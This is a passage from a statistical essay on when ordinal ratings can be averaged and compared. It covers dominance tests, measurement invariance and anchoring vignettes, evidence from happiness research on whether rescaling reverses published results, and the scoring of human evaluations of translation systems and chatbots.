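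| 2 | 60% | 100% | −0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | −0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 60% | 0% | +0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 60% | 0% | +0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |

Multiplying the differences by the original gaps gives +0.4, and multiplying them by the new gaps gives −0.2.

An increasing recoding can set the gaps to any positive numbers. If none of the differences is negative and at least one is positive, A's mean is higher under every recoding. If even one difference is negative, a large enough gap at that label puts B ahead. A's lead therefore survives every increasing recoding exactly when A first-order dominates B. This means that the share of ratings reaching each label is at least as large for A as for B, and is larger for A at some label. *PySDTest* (Lee and Whang, 2023), a guide to software for testing dominance, gives the same equivalence for continuous quantities such as investment returns.

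When dominance fails, some recoding reverses the means, but that recoding may not be plausible. To reverse the means in the example, the distance from 1 to 3 has to be more than 1.5 times the distance from 3 to 5, which is easy to believe. If only 1% of annotators gave A a 1 and the other 99% gave it a 5, the distance from 1 to 3 would have to be more than 99 times the distance from 3 to 5.

The same idea works for regression, where an analyst might estimate how ratings change with the length of a response. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) replaces each rating with 1 if it is above a cut-off and 0 otherwise, and estimates the coefficient again at every cut-off. If all these estimates have the same sign, no increasing recoding of the ratings can reverse the sign of the original coefficient.

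A dominance result can still mislead, because information is lost when annotators choose a label. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky consider an annotator whose utilities run from 0 to 5 and who rounds them up to whole numbers. Suppose one chatbot's answers are all worth 2.1 to her, while half of another's are worth 1.9 and half are worth 3. She rates all of the first chatbot's answers 3, but rates half of the second's 2 and half 3. The first chatbot's ratings dominate, although its answers are worth less to her on average (2.1 against 2.45).

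### Testing for dominance

One option may dominate another in a sample by chance. In *Consistent Tests for Stochastic Dominance*, Barrett and Donald (2003) developed a test whose null hypothesis is that A dominates B in the whole population, counting identical distributions as dominance. Lee and Whang describe the test for N ratings of each option as follows.

1. At every label, calculate the share of A's ratings at or below it, and subtract the same share for B. Under the null hypothesis, none of these differences is positive in the population.
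2. Take the largest difference and multiply it by √N.
3. Pool all the ratings, draw two new samples of N from the pool, and calculate the same statistic. Repeat this many times.
4. Reject dominance at the 5% level if the original statistic is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

Pooling makes the two distributions identical, which is the case where a true null hypothesis is hardest to distinguish from a false one. The test is therefore conservative about rejecting dominance in other cases.

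With 100 ratings each of A and B from the worked example, the largest difference is 0.4, at label 1. Samples drawn from the pooled ratings would give a largest difference above about 0.12 only 5% of the time, so the analyst rejects the hypothesis that A dominates B. In the reverse test, the largest difference is 0.6, at label 3, so the analyst also rejects the hypothesis that B dominates A. Some recodings must therefore favour A and others B.

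Pooling assumes that different people rated A and B. If the same annotators rated both, the analyst can use a method by Oliver Linton, Esfandiar Maasoumi and Yoon-Jae Whang. It calculates the statistic on many smaller subsets of annotators and keeps each person's ratings together.

Failing to reject dominance doesn't establish it, because the sample may be too small. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance* (Davidson and Duclos, 2008) therefore uses the opposite null hypothesis, that A does not dominate B. One version of the test calculates a t-statistic at each label except the highest, where both shares are always 100%. If the smallest t-statistic exceeds 1.645, the analyst can conclude at the 5% level that A dominates. The table gives an example in which A dominates in the sample.

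| Rating at or below | Share for A | Share for B | t with 40 ratings each | t with 200 ratings each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 1.51 | 3.38 |
| 2 | 15% | 35% | 2.12 | 4.75 |
| 3 | 35% | 60% | 2.31 | 5.17 |
| 4 | 70% | 85% | 1.63 | 3.65 |

With 200 ratings of each option, the analyst can conclude that A dominates. With 40, she can reject neither dominance nor non-dominance, so she should say that the question is open. The test is especially hard to pass when few ratings fall at the bottom of the scale, because every label has to pass. Davidson's sequel, also called *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, extends the test to cases where the same people rate both options.

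### Do groups use the scale alike?

Dominance tests protect a comparison of means against common recodings only if annotators share a scale. Measurement-invariance tests check whether groups, such as speakers of different languages, use a set of questions in the same way. They usually assume that each answer depends on a hidden quality q:

rating = intercept + loading × q + error

The loading is how much the rating rises when q rises by one unit, and the intercept is the expected rating when q is zero. The analyst fits this model to several groups at once, under increasingly strict conditions. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* describes the three levels of strictness.

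| Level | What must be equal across groups | What the analyst can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure the quality | Neither gaps nor averages |
| Metric | The loadings too | Gaps, and how they relate to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts too | Average levels |

Metric invariance resembles unit comparability, and scalar invariance resembles full comparability. Suppose English-speaking annotators rate an item of quality q at 1 + 0.8q, and Spanish-speaking annotators rate it at 2 + 0.8q. If every annotator rates both A and B, the intercepts cancel when an analyst subtracts one rating from the other, so the analyst can add the differences across annotators. But if English speakers rate only A and Spanish speakers rate only B, B gets an extra point that doesn't reflect its quality.

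At each step, the analyst checks whether the stricter model fits much worse. Analysts commonly accept it if the comparative fit index, which is close to 1 for a good fit, falls by no more than 0.01. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* notes that there is no consensus on the best index or cut-off. In *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education*, which compares Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples, the index changed by at most 0.007 when the loadings had to be equal. It fell by 0.023 to 0.061 when the intercepts also had to be equal, so the paper advises caution about comparing the two samples' averages.

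These tests can miss the rescaling that matters most for adding utilities. Suppose annotators rate accuracy, clarity and usefulness, and one group's loadings are half the other's on all three. Since nobody observes quality q directly, the analyst has to choose its unit, often by setting one loading to 1 in every group. The groups then seem to have equal loadings but different spreads of quality. The test detects a difference in loadings only when the ratio between the groups' loadings varies across questions.

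Rasch models, named after the statistician Georg Rasch, treat the rater as a separate part of the measurement. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply one to language models that label social media comments for hate speech. For comment n, question i, rater j and label k, their formula is

ln[P(label k) / P(label k − 1)] = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

Here θₙ is how hateful the comment is, δᵢ is the question's difficulty, αⱼ is the rater's severity and τₖ is the threshold for moving up to label k. A rater with a high αⱼ needs stronger evidence before calling something hateful. The model therefore corrects for raters who generally give higher or lower labels, but it has no separate factor for raters who spread their labels more widely.

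Sachdeva and Boudol compared nine language models with human raters on a ten-question survey. Scores based only on the language models' labels put comments in nearly the same order as the human scores (rank correlation 0.916). But the thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide were out of order, so the five labels on those questions didn't work as successive steps. The language models still agreed closely with one another about violence (Krippendorff's alpha 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement). High agreement between raters is therefore weak evidence that the gaps between points on a scale are meaningful.

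### Anchoring vignettes

A more direct way to compare scales is to have everyone rate the same examples. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) introduced anchoring vignettes for this purpose in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. People rate themselves, for instance on how easily they can move around, and also rate imaginary people described in short vignettes. Suppose a woman rates her own mobility 3 and that of a person in a vignette 2, while a man rates his own mobility 4 and that of the same imaginary person 5. He gives himself a higher number than she gives herself, but he rates himself below the imaginary person and she rates herself above.

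Developers could use two sample answers, one poor and one good, as anchors. Suppose the annotator who stays between 0 and 10 rates them 2 and 8, and the one who stays between 90 and 100 rates them 92 and 98. If the first annotator rates a new answer 5 and the second rates it 95, both place it halfway between the anchors. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend something similar for translation, where developers can supply reference answers for the best and worst cases, but think it is impossible for tasks such as storytelling, because good stories differ too much.

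The method relies on two assumptions. Response consistency means each person uses the scale the same way for the vignettes as for whatever else they are rating. Vignette equivalence means everyone understands each vignette as describing the same level, apart from random error.

In *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues designed an experiment to test the first assumption. People described and rated their own health, and in a later interview they rated vignettes that were really descriptions of themselves. If they use the scale consistently, the two ratings should match, provided the descriptions are accurate and their health hasn't changed.

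*Slipping anchor* used objective measurements of mobility and cognitive functioning from a survey of older people in England. Its stronger test rejected response consistency for both, although a weaker test did not reject it for cognitive functioning. The data also violated a necessary condition for vignette equivalence in both cases.

Response consistency may be easier to satisfy for annotators than for patients, because the anchors are answers like the others they rate. Vignette equivalence is harder to satisfy, because an annotator who values accuracy and one who values brevity may see different gaps between the two sample answers, even if they use numbers in the same way. Setting those gaps equal would then remove a real difference in how much they care.

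## How often rescaling changes results in real data

An analyst can use these tests to check one result at a time. Economists who study happiness have checked thousands of published results, because their surveys have the same weakness as annotators' ratings. A typical question offers the answers "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", and nobody knows how far apart these are. Most of this research recodes everyone's answers in the same way. Research on machine translation and chatbots covers far fewer results, but deals more directly with people who stretch the scale differently.

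### Reversing a comparison of happiness

In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that such answers can almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. "Very happy" covers every level of happiness above some threshold, so two people who choose it could differ greatly. First-order dominance is not enough to rank the groups, because it assumes one value for each label. With three possible answers and no assumption about how happiness varies within each, an analyst can rank two groups only if nobody in the happier group chooses the lowest answer and nobody in the other group chooses the highest, and even then the groups must meet a further condition.

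Researchers usually assume that happiness follows a normal distribution in each group, but recoding can still reverse the result.

1. Suppose group A has a higher mean than group B (m_A > m_B), but group B has a higher variance (v_B > v_A).
2. Replace each person's happiness h with exp(ch), where c is positive. This keeps everybody in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. A group's mean becomes exp(cm + c²v/2).
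3. B now has the higher mean if c is greater than 2(m_A − m_B)/(v_B − v_A).

If A has mean 1 and variance 1, and B has mean 0.9 and variance 1.44, any c above about 0.45 puts B ahead. If A has the higher variance instead, replacing h with −exp(−ch) stretches the bottom of the scale and can also put B ahead. Only exactly equal variances rule out both reversals.

In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) re-examined nine well-known findings, and none held without an assumption about the distribution of happiness. To show how extreme a recoding was, they compared the skewness it produced with that of US income and wealth. The table gives three of their examples.

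| Question | If happiness is normally distributed | After recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Did Americans become happier as national income rose, 1973–2006? | No, slightly less happy | Yes, but the increase is significant at the 5% level only if happiness is slightly more skewed than income |
| How harmful is a point of unemployment compared with a point of inflation, in 14 European countries? | 1.73 times as harmful | Equally harmful with mild skewness, and no longer harmful if happiness is as skewed as income |
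| Where does Nigeria rank among 59 countries? | Fifth | First or last, if happiness is as skewed as wealth |

The two recodings used for Nigeria stretch opposite ends of the scale, and the country rankings they produce correlate at only 0.19. Only Mexico and Uzbekistan stay in the top ten under both.

Bond and Lang interpret stretching the bottom of the scale as giving extra weight to the least happy people. This is close to Sen's objection to Harsanyi, since applying the same nonlinear rescaling to everyone's utilities can express a view about inequality. But stretching the bottom could also be a factual correction, if the difference between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" really is larger than the difference between "pretty happy" and "very happy". Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) insist on distinguishing these two interpretations in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales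 to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*

### Changing only the labels

Kaiser and Vendrik also argue that most of the reversals are implausible. They re-examined the American data by assigning one number to each answer. For each one-unit rise in the logarithm of national income per person, the share of "very happy" people fell by 5.35 percentage points and the share of "not too happy" people fell by 2.54 points. With the answers numbered 1, 2 and 3, mean happiness fell by about 0.028. Mean happiness would have risen if the gap between the numbers for the lower two answers were more than 2.11 times the gap for the upper two.

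Kaiser and Vendrik accept that a ratio of 2.11 might be plausible. But even if the upper gap shrinks to zero, the increase in happiness isn't statistically significant (p = 0.13). Bond and Lang found a significant increase because their method also lets happiness vary with income among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals that depend on such variation "highly speculative".

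The assumption that there is no such variation is also speculative, but Caspar Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur have since found some support for it. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, they compared life satisfaction recorded in separate categories with life satisfaction on a continuous scale. The two measures gave almost identical regression coefficients.

The economists Carsten Schröder and Shlomo Yitzhaki published a condition in 2017 for when relabelling can reverse the sign of the coefficient in a regression with one explanatory variable. Suppose five people rate their lives from 1 to 5 and report how many hours they exercise each week. An analyst can check the condition by sorting them by rating and keeping a running total of each person's hours minus the mean. If this total is positive at one boundary between ratings and negative at another, some relabelling that keeps the ratings in the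 same order reverses the coefficient's sign.

| Rating | Hours of exercise | Difference from the mean | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | 5 | +2 | 0 |

If the gaps between labels are equal, the coefficient on exercise is positive, so people who exercise more give higher ratings. The running total changes sign after the first label because the least satisfied person exercises more than average. The coefficient becomes negative if the gap between 1 and 2 is more than six times as large as each of the other gaps.

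The same idea explains the American result. Growth was associated with fewer people at both ends of the scale, so its effect on the mean depends on which end gets more weight. Kaiser and Vendrik extended the condition to regressions with several variables and applied it to a long-running German survey. For almost all the standard demographic variables they tested, reversing the effect was impossible or required an implausible scale.

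Jeffrey Bloem and Andrew Oswald pointed out in 2022 that comparing medians avoids the problem, because the person in the middle stays in the middle under any increasing recoding. But if the median answer in both groups is "pretty happy", the recorded answers tie. The median also leaves out how badly off the least happy people are, just as a majority vote left out Mr Smith's tiredness.

### How uneven are the gaps?

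Whether a reversal is plausible depends on how people use the labels. In April 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and then to move sliders along a line to show how far apart the numbers had seemed.

C measures how uneven the gaps between neighbouring labels are. It is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the largest possible standard deviation, so it is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. Reversing the result in the exercise example requires a C of about 0.56.

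The average C was between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on the correction for careless answers. About 36% of people said they had wanted equal gaps, and very few had a C above 0.5. The sliders started in random positions with an average C of about 0.3, so people who hardly moved them could have made the gaps look more uneven than they were. Other methods mostly gave lower figures. For example, when people rated their own height on a scale and then reported it in ordinary units, the average C was about 0.14.

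An 11-point scale with a C of only 0.2 could still have five gaps of 0.4 points and five of 1.6. On a three-point scale, the same C makes one gap 1.5 times the other. Reversing the American result requires a ratio of 2.11, or a C of about 0.36. That is well above the survey average, but the survey covered only an 11-point scale, and Kaiser and Vendrik think people use three-point scales less evenly.

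### Checking 28,522 coefficients

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced the regressions in 73 well-being papers published in leading economics journals between 2010 and 2025. For each of 28,522 coefficients, they looked for the least uneven recoding that would reverse its sign. They also checked whether recoding could change the statistical significance of the estimates that the papers discussed as findings.

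| Change | Share possible with any increasing recoding | Share possible with a C of up to about 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A coefficient changes sign | 60% | 25% |
| A significant finding loses significance at the 5% level | 24% | 15% |
| A non-significant finding becomes significant | 60% | 30% |

The 25% overstates the share of published conclusions that are in doubt. About 81% of the coefficients were for control variables, such as age or marital status, that the papers never printed. Hardly any findings that were significant at the 5% level changed sign with a C of up to 0.2. The figures also describe worst cases, because Kaiser and Lepinteur searched for the recodings that most undermined the results.

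Findings with weaker statistical evidence lost significance more easily. About 85% of findings with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose significance with a C of 0.15 to 0.20. Of the findings with p-values below 0.001, 95% stayed significant at the 5% level under every increasing recoding.

Happiness surveys aren't unusually vulnerable to rescaling. Recoding the answers without changing their order could reverse 41% of the well-being coefficients published in the five most prestigious economics journals, compared with 56% for attitudes to risk, 58% for trust and 44% for political preferences.

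The relative sizes of effects are much less stable than their signs. Kaiser and Lepinteur used a Gallup survey of 1.2 million Americans to estimate how much extra income would make up for being unemployed. With equal gaps, someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year. Allowing a C of 0.2 gives a range of $186,000 to $312,000. Unemployment lowers life satisfaction under every recoding, but a government weighing it against other harms, or anyone adding up utilities, also needs to know by how much.

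### Do different people mean the same by a number?

All these recodings change everyone's ratings in the same way. They don't adjust for some people spreading their ratings more widely than others, which is the kind of difference that matters most when adding up several people's ratings.

*The comparability of subjective scales* gives a reason to expect people to use scales alike. Survey respondents want to be understood, so they interpret the scale as they expect others to. If everyone does this, they should settle on similar meanings without discussing them. The paper calls this the Grice–Schelling hypothesis, after the philosopher Paul Grice and the economist Thomas Schelling. It may explain why most people take a 7 to mean "fairly satisfied". But if people treat 10 as "as satisfied as I could be", they could agree on the labels and still differ in how much satisfaction a 10 represents.

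Bond and Lang used surveys with at least four possible answers to test the hypothesis that different groups use the same thresholds between answers. They rejected this hypothesis in every case, including comparisons between age groups and between years. Their test assumes that happiness follows a normal distribution or an exponential recoding of one, so a rejection could also mean that this assumption is wrong. With very large samples, even trivial differences in thresholds can be statistically significant.

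### Machine translation

Until 2016, the organisers of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, asked annotators to rank translations. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky report that in a trial that year, annotators instead scored translations from 0 to 100. The resulting rankings of systems correlated strongly with the old ones, and WMT adopted the scores in 2017. The change therefore made little difference to the overall order, although a strong correlation can hide changes between systems that are close together.

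WMT converted each annotator's scores to z-scores before averaging them, to allow for strict and lenient annotators. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky object that this doesn't correct uneven gaps, such as when an annotator sees a bigger difference between 1 and 2 than between 2 and 3. They add that z-scores may not make annotators comparable because the scores needn't be normally distributed. I think the more basic problem is that z-scores give every annotator the same mean and spread whatever the distribution, which is right only if the translations each annotator saw deserved the same mean and spread.

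In practice, annotators may see different systems. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, ran simulations based on real WMT data and found that including an unusually good or bad system could change how the others ranked. To see how z-scores can cause this, suppose two annotators use the scale in the same way, and everyone agrees that system B deserves 80 and system A deserves 70.

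| What the annotators rate | A's z-score | B's z-score | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: A (70), C (90), E (20). Second: B (80), C (90), D (85) | +0.34 | −1.22 | A |
| First: A (70), C (90), D (85). Second: B (80), C (90), D (85) | −1.37 | −1.22 | B |

In the first row, the first annotator happens to rate E, a very poor system. This lowers her mean and makes A look good by comparison. Averaging the raw scores would put B ahead in both rows, but the averages would be biased if one annotator really were stricter than the other. Having every annotator rate the same systems would remove this problem, though an outlier could still change how much weight each annotator gets.

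Standardisation can also remove real disagreement. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, note that a translation may be ideal in one dialect and wrong in another. Annotators may also lack the context to judge it, for example when the target language marks gender and the source doesn't. If an annotator gives low scores for reasons like these, correcting them as if she were merely strict would hide a fault in the translation.

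More recent WMT evaluations rely heavily on annotators marking individual errors. In a common version, a major error adds five penalty points and a minor one adds one. The score then depends less on what each annotator means by 80 out of 100, but the penalties are also a scale, and changing them can change which system wins. If one system makes one major error per page and another makes four minor ones, the second wins with 4 penalty points against 5. If a major error adds only three points, the first wins.

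### Ratings of chatbots and stories

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also tested whether ratings give a different ranking from a direct question about which writer is better. They showed 90 people stories by humans and by four versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. From smallest to largest, the versions are Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. The participants rated each story from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, that one writer was better than another.

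| Comparison | Average chance that the first is better | Average rating, first minus second |
|---|---|---|
| Ada and humans | 42.0% | −0.82 |
| Babbage and Ada | 68.8% | +0.64 |
| Curie and Babbage | 63.0% | +0.32 |
| Davinci and Curie | 57.5% | +0.24 |
| Humans and Davinci | 54.4% | −0.39 |

The same writer comes out ahead under both methods in four of the five comparisons. The exception is humans against Davinci, whose stories people in earlier research found hard to tell apart. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected each model to beat the next smaller one, humans to beat Ada, and humans and Davinci to tie. They report that the probability question gave all five expected results, while the ratings gave only two.

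However, this count treats p-values below 0.10 as significant. At the usual 5% level, the probability question gives four expected results, because its preference for humans over Ada is no longer significant. The ratings give three, because they no longer show a significant preference for Davinci over humans. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that the tests of ratings had almost perfect power to detect differences as large as those observed. That is hard to reconcile with two of the expected differences not being significant, so imprecise ratings remain a possible explanation.

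The average of people's probabilities depends on how confidently they answer, as well as on which option they favour. If three people put the chance that A is better at 60%, 60% and 10%, the average is 43%, which favours B even though two of the three lean towards A, because the third person sounds more certain. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think probabilities are comparable between people because everyone's answer lies between 0 and 1, but that shared range doesn't remove this effect.

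Rounding utilities up to whole-number ratings can also reverse a comparison, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that this can happen only if the true averages are less than one point apart. All five rating differences in the table are smaller than one point, so rounding alone could account for any of them.

Chatbot users may also give many conversations the top rating. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) examined about 3,600 conversations that users had rated from 1 to 5, and 44% of them had received a 5. Recoding the ratings cannot separate these conversations from one another. An expert reviewed 50 of them and gave 27 a 4 or less. The paper concludes that the users' ratings were extremely noisy. But the expert may just have been stricter, and could still rank conversations in a similar order to the users. Reviewing some lower-rated conversations as well would help to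 tell these explanations apart.

PRISM, a more detailed dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains scores from 1 to 100 that 1,500 people from 75 countries gave to answers from 21 language models. Each person has an identifier, so an analyst can rank the models by average score, by average z-score (computed within each person), or by counting which answer each person scored higher.

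Participants in PRISM chose their own topics, so differences in the range or spread of their scores could come from the topics rather than from how people use the scale. Counting only which of two answers to the same prompt scored higher avoids this problem, but ignores how strongly the participant preferred it.

### Which differences survive

In Kaiser and Lepinteur's estimates from the Gallup survey, rescaling can reverse large differences as well as small ones. The table shows how much higher or lower each group rated their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, with the other characteristics held constant.

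| Group | Difference in rating | Smallest C that reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | −0.66 | No recoding does |
| Highly educated people | +0.34 | 0.34 |
| Women | +0.29 | No recoding does |
| People who aren't white | +0.15 | 0.46 |
| People with children | +0.05 | No recoding does |

The difference for highly educated people is more than six times as large as the one for people with children, but rescaling can reverse only the larger one. Rescaling cannot reverse a difference, however small, that has the same sign at every cut-off on the scale. It can reverse a larger difference if, for example, a group has fewer people at both the bottom and the top of the scale.

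Kaiser and Lepinteur give a formula for the smallest C that reverses a coefficient β, which holds as long as the recoding it implies keeps every gap positive:

C = |β| / (R√((K − 2)V))

Here K is the number of labels, R is the difference between the highest and lowest label, and V is the variance of the estimated effect across the cut-offs. Larger effects are therefore more robust to rescaling, but a large effect can still be fragile if it varies a lot across the cut-offs. Nigeria's move from first to last fits this pattern, because recodings that stretch one end of the scale have the largest effect on countries where happiness is widely spread.

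In the 73 papers, statistical significance, measured by the t-statistic, was the strongest predictor of whether an effect's sign could reverse, stronger than the effect's size. At similar t-statistics, effects from natural experiments, such as policy reforms, were about 9 percentage points less likely to be reversible than effects of people's own characteristics.

When each person's scale can vary separately, making every rating difference larger doesn't make the group's choice harder to reverse. Suppose 60 annotators rate A ten points above B and 50 rate B ten points above A. The reversal threshold from the previous section is √(600/500), or about 1.10, so B could win if A's supporters had slightly exaggerated their preferences and B's had slightly understated theirs. The threshold would be the same if every difference were one point instead of ten. If 90 annotators preferred A and 20 preferred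 B, it would rise to about 2.1.
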